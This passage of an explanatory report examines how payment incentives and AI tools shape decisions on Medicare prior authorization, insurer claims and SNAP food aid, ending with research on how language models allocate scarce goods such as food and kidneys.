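The patients' cases are equally strong in both columns, and only the doctors' persistence differs. For the expensive service, the company earns more from a wrong refusal than from a correct approval, even when 80 percent of wrong refusals are overturned, because it earns nothing from an approval. The formula alone would not stop a company from refusing treatment to make money, though this does not mean that the companies do so.

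CMS could have paid for the reviews differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative arm, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. They therefore gain nothing from denials. CMS has also paid auditors contingency fees in the past, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

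### What the safeguards change

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several protections against wrong refusals, including a requirement that a licensed clinician review every refusal. The review adds a cost to each refusal and gives someone with medical training a chance to catch the software's mistakes. But the clinician works for the company that gains from the refusal, and a busy clinician may trust the software too readily.

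Figures from Texas, which cover only a short period, suggest that a physician's review can make a large difference. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, the *Washington Post* reported that about 62 percent of requests there were approved at first, and 84 percent after physicians reviewed those that had failed. The physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58 percent. That is reassuring about their review, but such a high rate raises doubts about the first step.

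CMS also audits the companies' decisions and counts the results towards their quality scores. A company with the worst possible score loses 10 percent of its payments, which it could recover by making 11 percent more refusals that stand (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS can impose a stronger penalty by withholding payment altogether or expelling a company from the test. It may be reluctant to expel a company, though, because a state would then have no reviewer until CMS found another.

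A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, so it has no financial reason to refuse the same request repeatedly, but the limit does not reduce what it earns from the first refusal. Under the participant guide, a request made 120 days or more after the first decision counts as new, so a company could apparently earn more than one payment for a patient who needs regular injections.

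The company bears the cost of resubmissions, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. As the table shows, this incentive is strongest for cheap treatments that doctors keep requesting and much weaker for an expensive implant.

The right of appeal is limited. DLA Piper points out that a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and having the claim denied. A doctor who won't perform a $10,000 procedure without knowing whether Medicare will pay can resubmit the request but can't appeal.

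As a safeguard, doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent of them approved can earn an exemption from review for a year or more. Companies may set a lower threshold, which Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* gives as 80 percent in Washington State. Companies have a reason to grant these exemptions generously, because reviewing a doctor whose requests nearly always pass costs them money and earns them very little.

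### A launch date that CMS would not move

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about the test and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The pages show that about a month before the Ohio launch, Innovaccer, the company reviewing care there, warned CMS that its software would lack some functions and that nobody had fully tested it. Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and too little time to try out the whole process with doctors and hospitals.

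Because CMS had decided not to delay, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In April 2026, Innovaccer had still not finished building or testing some features.

A dated document like this can show why a system went into use early, and this one suggests that the buyer was responsible. Innovaccer had no rival in Ohio and told CMS that it lacked time. By approving everything, it also gave up the payments it could have earned from refusals. Competition may have mattered earlier, because companies applied in July 2025 knowing that the test would start in January, and an applicant that asked for more time might have lost its place to one that didn't. But the published records don't show any company promising too much for that reason.

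A second batch of records followed in October. Cohen and Guariglia introduce it in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). It includes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies during the first three months. Hanson quotes from these letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| State | Company | What CMS complained of |
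|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | The company had sent doctors and patients no decision letters (27 February) |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days (6 February) |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The online portal, due on 5 January, missed an extended deadline of 5 February |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No complaint in these letters |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No complaint in these letters |
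| Washington | Virtix Health | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of denials raised questions (17 March) |

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others, and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. The letters do not show that anyone lost care they needed.

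Companies aren't paid for requests they leave unanswered, so most of these failures are better evidence of a rushed start than of greed. The blank letters are more worrying, because a doctor who isn't told why a request failed will find it harder to correct. If the doctor gives up, the refusal stands and the company keeps its payment.

### Refusals and waiting times

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests, but many of the services they review are routine. CMS picked the services in WISeR because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could mean either that the companies are too strict or that many requests are unjustified. Independent doctors could settle this by reviewing a random sample of approvals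 and refusals without knowing which were which.

The evidence on delays is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Washington State, the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Senator Maria Cantwell's office. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Cantwell opposes the test, and the report is inconsistent about whether the four to eight weeks refer to the wait for approval or for the procedure itself. But CMS's own letters also describe long delays in other states.

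The report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. As CMS intended, Virtix earned nothing under the formula for a refusal it reversed within 120 days. But neither the company nor CMS owed Edgerly anything for the delay.

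Other patients lose time even when they aren't refused care. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to a clinic every three months for an injection in his spine. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Curry spent ten hours on the road for one injection this year because he learned on the first trip that he now needed approval.

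Congress has come close to ending the test. In May 2026, GAO found that the notice creating WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's finding allowed Democrats to force a Senate vote on repeal, which they lost 46 to 50 along party lines on 16 July, as Olsen reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would have cut off the test's funding, but the bill stalled. Current government funding runs out on 11 December, so the next spending bill could decide whether the test continues.

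### Waste worth cutting

Unneeded medical care is a real problem. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. Unneeded procedures can also injure people. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists pain, bleeding and infection among the risks, and gives keyhole surgery for arthritic knees as an example of a procedure that some patients undergo without benefit. A correct refusal can protect a patient as well as save money, and a reviewer who approved everything would also do harm.

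Traditional Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, more than 20 times as much as in 2019, and government inspectors found several cases of fraud. But KFF calculates that the average price per treatment rose by 820 percent in that time, to $21,200, while the share of patients who received one rose by only 84 percent. Prior authorization can reduce the number of treatments but not their price.

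In a separate change that required no AI, CMS cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide. Since January 2026 it has paid a fixed rate of about $127 per square centimetre in most cases, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 percent.

KFF concludes that WISeR itself will probably have only a modest effect in its first year. In 2024, about 207,500 of the 6.4 million people with traditional Medicare in the six states received one of the services it reviews. Nationally, 86 percent of the people who used these services had treatment for orthopaedic pain, and only 9 percent had skin substitutes. The test therefore mostly affects people like Edgerly and Curry.

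The new price also changes what the companies can earn. At 2024 prices, refusing a skin substitute would have earned a company about $5,300 (25 percent of $21,200) before the discount and the quality adjustment. If the benchmark falls in line with the new rate, the same refusal would earn about $460. Refusing a nerve stimulator, which costs $17,200 on average, would earn about $4,300. These rough figures, based on national averages, suggest that the companies now have much more to gain from refusing implants than from refusing skin substitutes, the most notorious source of waste.

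CMS has considered expanding WISeR. A planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs with no public coverage criteria as possible additions. CMS has defended the test as safe because it covers only services that are safe to delay and have published criteria. That defense would no longer hold if some of these services were added.

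### Private insurers and nH Predict

Private insurers were using software to limit care long before WISeR. Many older Americans belong to Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, so it gains from refusing care even without a special payment formula.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The program predicts how many days of nursing care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families accuse UnitedHealth of using these predictions to cut care short against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed.

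The families allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the first figure doesn't show that 90 percent of all refusals are wrong. But if both figures are right, fewer than 1 in 500 refusals are overturned. Even a very high error rate would then cost the insurer almost nothing, as in the left-hand column of the WISeR example.

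A Senate subcommittee that investigated the largest Medicare Advantage insurers found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase could be due to the software, a decision by managers to be stricter, or both. Humana refused care after a hospital stay more than 16 times as often as it refused requests in general, according to a summary by Kaizen Automation, a software company. That figure is harder to interpret, because requests in general include many cheap and routine ones that an insurer would rarely refuse.

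### Where language models come in

nH Predict is a narrow model that only estimates the length of a stay.

Nobody outside can say with any confidence whether the WISeR software is narrow too. CMS writes of "enhanced technology", including AI and machine learning, but does not say which models the companies use. EFF notes that the public knows little about how the systems work or what data the companies trained them on. It has asked for any tests of accuracy, bias and "hallucinations", meaning invented facts, which are a typical fault of language models. (Cohere Health, the company in Texas, is not the Canadian language-model developer Cohere.)

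Language models are useful in this work mainly for reading and writing. A request may come with dozens of pages of notes, and a model can look for the relevant passages, compare them with the coverage rules and draft a letter. Vendors sell such tools to insurers and sell hospitals similar ones that draft requests and appeals.

A language model can work from the text of a rule, which makes it cheaper to extend prior authorization to more services, and easier to do so before anyone has measured how often the model misses a sentence that would have justified the treatment.

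### Insurers' software against hospitals' software

Insurers and hospitals have opposite interests in each claim. Both buy software to win more claims, and each side's purchases increase the other's need for it. Insurers use the software to find requests they can refuse and bills they can reduce, while hospitals use it to find everything they can bill for, prepare requests that insurers will approve, and challenge refusals.

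Suppose a clerk needs an hour, at a cost of $50, to write an appeal that has an even chance of success. The hospital will appeal only if the claim is worth more than $100. If software cuts the cost to $5, the hospital will appeal any claim worth more than $10. The insurer then receives many more appeals and needs software to read them. If the insurer ends up approving the same treatments as before, both sides have paid for software and gained nothing. But neither can stop alone, because a hospital that appealed less would lose income and an insurer that checked less would pay more.

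This is the clearest commercial race in deciding who gets medical care. Many insurers and hospitals choose their own tools, and those that fall behind lose money immediately. In WISeR, by contrast, CMS decided the pace and each company was the only one in its state.

Published evidence about the race is thin. An executive at CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital group, told Modern Healthcare that initial refusals there amount to $3 billion in billed charges, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. Refusals rose by 7 percent in the first nine months of the group's 2026 fiscal year. The $3 billion overstates the loss, because hospitals' list prices are usually much higher than what insurers pay and some refusals will have been reversed. The 7 percent may partly reflect more requests. CommonSpirit also has an interest in making insurers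 look bad. Neither figure shows how much of the change is due to software.

Other hospital groups told Modern Healthcare that insurers review some expensive procedures a second time after approving them. Hospitals in Washington State have hired staff and added hours to deal with prior authorization, mostly because of WISeR and its faulty portal.

Unlike most of the races described so far, this one may sometimes protect the people at risk. If appeals become cheap enough that doctors challenge every wrong refusal instead of one in eight, wrong refusals become much less profitable, as in the WISeR example. Patients are better off if their doctor has good appeal software, but small practices may not be able to afford it, and an insurer that can predict which doctors will appeal could refuse the other doctors' requests more often. Hospitals can also use the same software to inflate bills, which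 gives insurers a legitimate reason to check more.

Patients wait while hospitals and insurers argue, and either side can profit from unreliable software. A hospital that files 100 appeals, 20 of them with errors, may still recover more money than one that files 30 without errors. An insurer can accept some wrong refusals if few people challenge them. Some states now restrict refusals made by AI alone, but these laws do little to reduce the delays or the cost of the disputes.

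In July 2025, the same week the government announced WISeR, dozens of private insurers promised to require prior authorization for fewer treatments and to answer requests faster. Promising jointly spares each insurer the cost of being the only one to cut back on reviews. But the promise is voluntary, and one of its main goals, immediate approval of most requests, isn't due until 2027.

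## AI in decisions on food aid

Congress has given states a financial reason to be strict with food aid, much as Medicare's review formula rewards private companies for refusing treatment, and several states have turned to AI for help. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, costs more than $100 billion a year. It helps roughly 36 million Americans buy groceries, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

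### How a caseworker arrives at a benefit

States run SNAP under federal rules. A caseworker checks who lives in a household, what they earn and what they pay for expenses such as rent. In general, income must be below 130 percent of the federal poverty line before deductions and below 100 percent after them. There is also a limit on savings, though many states apply looser limits. Many adults must work or train for 80 hours a month to get more than three months of benefits in three years. The 2025 budget law extended this requirement to people up to age 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025).

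A household's monthly benefit is the maximum for its size minus 30 percent of its income after deductions. If the maximum is $800 and the income after deductions is $1,000, the household gets $500. If the caseworker missed $200 of wages, the correct benefit was $440 and the state overpaid by $60.

Reviewers check a random sample of households each month to estimate the state's payment error rate, the share of benefit money that it pays out in the wrong amount. Overpayments and underpayments both add to the rate. An error generally counts only if it exceeds a set limit, and then it counts in full. The limit for fiscal year 2026 was $58, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025).

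USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent. Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33. Even a perfectly accurate error checker would therefore cut benefits by about seven times as much as it raised them.

### What one tier is worth

Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay a share of that cost from fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. The table shows what this would mean for Michigan, whose rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that Michigan would owe about $300 million, and the other amounts in the table are based on that estimate.

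| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Michigan's approximate yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $300 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $450 million |

Michigan would save about $150 million a year by moving down one tier. To do so, it would have to cut its error rate by 1.9 percentage points, or roughly $57 million in wrong payments, so it would save more than twice the value of the errors it corrected. A rise of only 0.11 points would cost it another $150 million.

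The law also has an odd exception that lets a state delay payment if its error rate reaches 13.33 percent. The delay is one or two years, depending on the year in which the rate was that high. Georgia, at 15.21 percent, would owe nothing in fiscal 2028, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year, may owe about $100 million.

The samples are so small that chance can move a state between tiers. Brookings notes that a state measured at 8.5 percent can't be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1 or 10.9 percent. A state that buys AI could therefore move down a tier even if the software did nothing, or stay in the same tier even if it worked. To find out whether the software worked, the state would have to compare similar cases with and without it.

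### Refusals that don't count

A state's payment error rate doesn't include wrongful refusals of eligible families. A separate measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, covers wrongful refusals and terminations, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that it carries no comparable penalty.

A state can therefore improve its score by losing the households whose benefits are hard to calculate. Suppose 1,000 eligible families each receive $300 a month. The average error is $9 for the 800 families with steady incomes and $90 for the 200 whose wages change from week to week. The state then demands so much extra paperwork from these 200 families that half of them give up.

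| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Families receiving benefits | 1,000 | 900 |
| Monthly benefits | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Monthly errors | $25,200 | $16,200 |
| Payment error rate | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| State's share | 10% | 5% |
| State's monthly cost | $30,000 | $13,500 |

The state's cost falls by more than half, but the remaining families' benefits are no more accurate and 100 eligible families get nothing. Software that predicts which cases are likely to contain errors would make this easier by showing the state whom to ask for more documents. A caseworker could also use the same predictions to correct those cases without refusing anyone.

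Arizona shows that eligible families can lose food aid without any use of AI. The state laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded more documents. At one point, applicants reported needing a signed statement that nobody else lived in their home. The number of people receiving SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in the ten months after the budget law passed. Some people will have lost benefits because of the law's stricter eligibility rules, but Bergh and Rosenbaum also describe people who couldn't get through on the phone for a required interview.

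Bergh and Rosenbaum work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost share. Defenders of the cost share also have a reasonable argument. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, Turman (2026) objects to letting states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers. In *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, Rachidi (2026) argues that low-income households suffer most from improper payments. Families usually have to repay an overpayment, even if the agency caused it, and underpaid families have less to eat. A state that paid nothing for its mistakes had less reason to prevent them. The incentive would be much better if wrongful refusals cost a state as much as overpayments.

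### What the tools decide

States and cities use AI for quite different parts of food aid work, and in most cases the public doesn't know what kind of model they use.

| Tool | Type of AI | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's case reader | Undisclosed, on a Google platform | Flags possible errors in a case | Caseworker |
| New York City's error checker | Undisclosed, on Amazon's AWS | Flags mismatches before a worker submits a case | Caseworker |
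| Florida's planned system | Unclear | Checks eligibility | Unclear |
| SNAP Policy Navigator | General-purpose (Claude) | Answers questions about the rules | Caseworker |

Michigan's staff can review only a small share of cases by hand. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the new tool would scan every case before benefits go out and flag those most likely to contain an error. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reports that the tool uses Vertex AI, a Google platform on which customers can run both language models and narrower models. The department says it doesn't use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases. That rules out pasting a family's file into a public chatbot but would allow a language model inside the state's own system.

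Knezek also said that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", which is a different and harder task. Suppose software catches 90 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. If 30 percent of cases contain a payment error, about 11 percent of its flags will be wrong. If only 1 percent involve fraud, about 85 percent of the same software's flags will be wrong. The law professor Michele Gilman made the same general point to the Michigan Advance and asked how well the state had tested the tool. In its answers, the department discussed privacy and human review but gave no error rate.

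New York City developed its checker with the consulting firm McKinsey. Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that about 70 employees are testing it for "unintended consequences" before the city extends its use. The tool flags calculations that don't add up, and the worker can correct them before submitting the case. This is a sensible way to introduce such software, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of an employee's time, as long as the employee doesn't respond to it by asking the family for more documents.

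Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Florida lawmakers put money for an AI check of SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget. Other lawmakers questioned the plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Florida's SNAP error rate was 12.97 percent, which would cost the state around $900 million a year. Getting below 10 percent would save it $300 million. Nevada and West Virginia have also invested in AI that flags problems in SNAP cases, according to Blake.

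The clearest use of general-purpose AI is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the non-profit Code for America announced with Anthropic in May 2026. A caseworker might ask how a change in a client's income affects the benefit, and Claude replies in plain language with sources and suggested next steps. Code for America's Jana Rhyu stressed that the tool explains policy and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). The two organisations also plan tools for reviewing documents and drafting messages to clients.

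A wrong answer about the rules can still lead to a wrong refusal. New York City's earlier chatbot, which also used generative AI, told landlords that they could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a government tool that gave inaccurate legal advice. The Navigator's answers include sources, which make such mistakes easier to catch. But one former caseworker compared the job to an inbox that is always full, and caseworkers under that pressure may not check many of the sources.

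### Turning the rules into code

A language model can also help to write ordinary software that calculates benefits. Programmers have to translate long policy manuals into code, and do it again whenever Congress changes the rules. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments on whether language models could speed this up for SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

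In the first experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about the rules in several states and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers about SNAP averaged 4.1 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.8 for completeness. When a question asked for all the eligibility criteria, completeness fell to 2.0. Scores for current, state-specific information were lowest when the question involved a particular income, which is a serious fault in a programme with income limits. The answers often gave wrong information in confident language.

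In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the official manuals and asked it to summarise the rules. California's SNAP manual was 1,395 pages long. The third experiment tested whether the model could extract rules, such as income limits, in a form that software can read. The researchers compared its output with values they had checked by hand. In the fourth, the model wrote code to determine eligibility. The researchers concluded that language models can help, especially with detailed instructions and simple rules, but that complicated rules still need human review.

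The team ran these tests between June 2024 and February 2025. Current models are far better at programming, so the scores are a poor guide to how they would perform. The two people who scored the first two experiments were also not experts in the states' policies. Writing the rules as code still has a strong advantage over asking a language model to judge each family, because the model may make a different mistake each time. A wrong income limit in code would affect every household near that limit, but a tester can find it with a few invented families and correct it once.

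### Forty thousand accusations in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan began using narrow, rule-based software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment insurance. Within two years the state's unemployment agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud and demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid them. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

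According to an advocacy group cited by the Michigan Advance, MiDAS treated any discrepancy as fraud and gave people ten days to respond. It also averaged their income over time instead of using individual pay cheques. For example, if someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, averaging would spread those earnings across the quarter at $600 a week, and the person would seem to have hidden seven weeks of wages while claiming benefits.

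A few dozen test cases with irregular wages would probably have exposed this fault. MiDAS is therefore good evidence of the harm an agency can do by acting on untested software, but weak evidence about language models. It also doesn't show that competition between vendors was to blame. Staff still decide each case with the new case reader, which is an important difference from MiDAS. That protection depends on whether they have the time and confidence to overrule a flag.

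Arkansas had similar trouble with a narrow algorithm that set hours of home care for people on Medicaid. Thousands lost hours they were eligible for, according to Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state. He told Axios that for the first year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

### What people gain from faster and better decisions

The old system also fails people. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of food aid refusals improperly or without adequate notice. That figure includes faulty letters, so not all of those applicants were eligible, but it is still a poor baseline for human decisions. In much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment benefits waited over a month for them, as pandemic claims reached up to 33 times the normal level in some states.

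AI could shorten such waits. One state claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example of states experimenting without enough safeguards. Faster decisions help only if they are correct, since an agency could also clear a backlog by refusing every applicant. Ho and colleagues argue that it is realistic for agencies to test such systems, because the US tax agency has long evaluated its telephone help lines, including their automated parts.

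There is better evidence from Togo, where a narrow model helped choose who received emergency cash during the pandemic. The government had no complete register of poor households, so researchers used satellite images to find the poorest areas and trained a model to estimate people's poverty from how they used their mobile phones. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. But it wrongly left out 9 to 35 percent more people than a full register would have, and it couldn't reach anyone without a phone. A register would have taken much longer to build, though, and people needed the money immediately.

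### Food in emergencies

Humanitarian agencies mostly use narrow AI to decide where food should go, not which family gets it. The UN World Food Programme's HungerMap, for instance, uses machine learning to estimate hunger in places without recent surveys. A bad estimate could lead an agency to send too little food to a whole district, though staff can compare the estimate with local reports.

There seems to be no public example of an aid agency letting a language model choose who gets a ration. Agencies could easily use such models for less direct tasks, such as translating complaints or summarising field reports. A poor summary might still influence a decision. General-purpose AI rationing food in a famine is therefore a concern about the future more than a current practice.

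In 2019 the World Food Programme announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir to analyse its supply chains. Privacy campaigners objected, and the agency replied that Palantir would not receive data identifying aid recipients. The deal shows that a defence contractor can also find work in food aid, but it does not show that Palantir rushed an untested system into use. Since donors cut the agency's funding sharply in 2025, it has had its own reasons to look for cheaper ways to decide who receives food.

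### Who sets the pace

The federal budget law is the main reason states are rushing to adopt AI in SNAP. Michigan's officials named it as a reason for the case reader, and WLRN traces Florida's plan to the law's cost share. The law also cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent starting in October 2026, so a caseworker who costs $100,000 a year costs the state $75,000 instead of $50,000, just when it needs more accurate work. New staff often take a year or more to become fully proficient, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum, which makes software that can start within months more attractive.

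Rivalry between sellers may still influence what a state buys and how much testing a company proposes. A general-purpose platform such as Google's also lets a state move faster than it could by developing a model from scratch. But no launch date in these cases moved because of a competitor. In New York, Mayor Mamdani cancelled McKinsey's $9 million contract, but the city kept the tool and planned to continue the work with its own staff. If the consultant's sales effort had been the main reason for the project, the project would probably have ended with the contract.

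The deadlines are less urgent for new purchases than they look. Under current law, a state's payments in fiscal 2028 depend on its error rate in 2025 or 2026, and those in fiscal 2029 on its rate in 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so a tool that a state switches on in December 2026 cannot change its payments for either year. It would first affect payments in fiscal 2030. Three more months of testing would take up three of the ten months left in fiscal 2027. That could reduce the tool's effect on that year's error rate by more than 30 percent, because caseworkers approve many of the sampled households months before the review.

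Congress may soon relax the pressure. On 6 December 2026, leaders of both chambers' agriculture committees released a draft farm bill that would postpone the cost share to fiscal 2030 (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay but softened their position after the midterm elections (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the change, and the bill has not become law.

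If it passes, it will help show what drives these purchases. States that were hurrying because of the penalty will probably lengthen their pilots or postpone their launches. If states keep to the same dates, the reason for their hurry is more likely to be staff shortages, a belief that the software works, or pressure from the companies that sell it.

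## How language models share out scarce goods in tests

Insurers and food agencies mostly use AI to check files, answer questions and draft letters, and a person is meant to confirm the decision. In experiments, however, some researchers have asked language models to choose the recipients. The results give some idea of how ready such a system would be if a company offered one now.

An agency could test a model in five steps:

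1. Write down what counts as a good allocation.
2. Give the model cases with a known right answer and count its mistakes.
3. Repeat each case with a different order or wording, and count how often the answer changes.
4. Compare the model's choices with those of the people or formula that decide now, including cases on which people disagree.
5. Let staff use the model on past cases while a control group works without it.

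### Standards that conflict

Writing down what counts as a good allocation is harder than it sounds. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, use an example with three goods and two people. Suppose the goods are rice, oil and beans, and two households value them as follows:

| | Rice | Oil | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

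An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. It is equitable if everyone places the same value on their own share. Total welfare is the sum of the values that people place on their own shares.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total | Standard met | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Oil | 45 | 40 | 85 | Envy-free | Nobody gets the beans |
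| Beans | Rice | 35 | 35 | 70 | Equitable | Ana would rather have the rice, and nobody gets the oil |
| Rice, beans | Oil | 80 | 40 | 120 | Highest total | Ben would rather have Ana's share |

Handing out all three goods always leaves at least one household envious. Each household values the whole set at 100, so to avoid envy each would need a share it values at 50 or more, and no complete split achieves that. Giving out nothing would be both envy-free and equitable, so an agency also needs a rule against waste.

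Envy-freeness and equitability are no help in deciding who gets a single kidney, because the patient who goes without will always envy the one who gets it. The choice has to depend on something else, such as need, expected benefit, waiting time or a lottery.

### Dividing several goods

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten small problems of this kind to four models from 2024 and asked each one for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. In an earlier study, people given the same problems chose equitable allocations 31 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 to 8.5 percent for the models. Llama 3 chose the highest total in 36 percent of its answers, three times as often as people did. In one problem, a third of the people chose a perfectly equal split, but the models chose it in only one of their 400 answers.

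The results changed when the models could choose from a menu of allocations: GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. When the models had to work out an allocation themselves, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equal shares. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore have been due to poor calculation, and current models are much better at calculating.

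Small changes in presentation also had large effects. Requiring the answer in a fixed format changed the most common answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. In one problem with that format, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same fair allocation 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times after Hosseini and Khanna listed the goods in a different order. If an agency used such a model to allocate food, the order in which the items were listed could change what a family received.

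Newer models have different faults. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared several models' judgments with those of 150 people. Each person or model took the role of one of four pirates and judged its own share in imaginary divisions of ten items. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave the same answer as the person it was paired with 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4.

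The models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted an envy-free share, but the most advanced ones almost never accepted a share that met only a weaker standard, such as that any envy would disappear if the other pirate gave up one item. People accepted such shares about half the time. Han and colleagues point out that a strictly fair division often doesn't exist when the goods can't be split. A model that accepts only strictly fair divisions could therefore reject a reasonable compromise while the supplies stay in a warehouse.

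The wording of the question also affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total, or whether another pirate had done better. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Whoever writes the instructions for an allocation system may therefore be setting its policy without realising it. But the models were judging their own shares, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how they would divide goods among other people.

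### One kidney and two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between two patients. The basic test had 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model went through all the pairs 60 times.

Models mostly agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They disagreed with the majority more when the patients differed in how many dependents they had, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer. In a larger comparison with 289 people, respondents usually gave age more weight than drinking, but made exceptions. Several models had a rigid order of priorities. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, no matter how ill that patient was or how much they drank.

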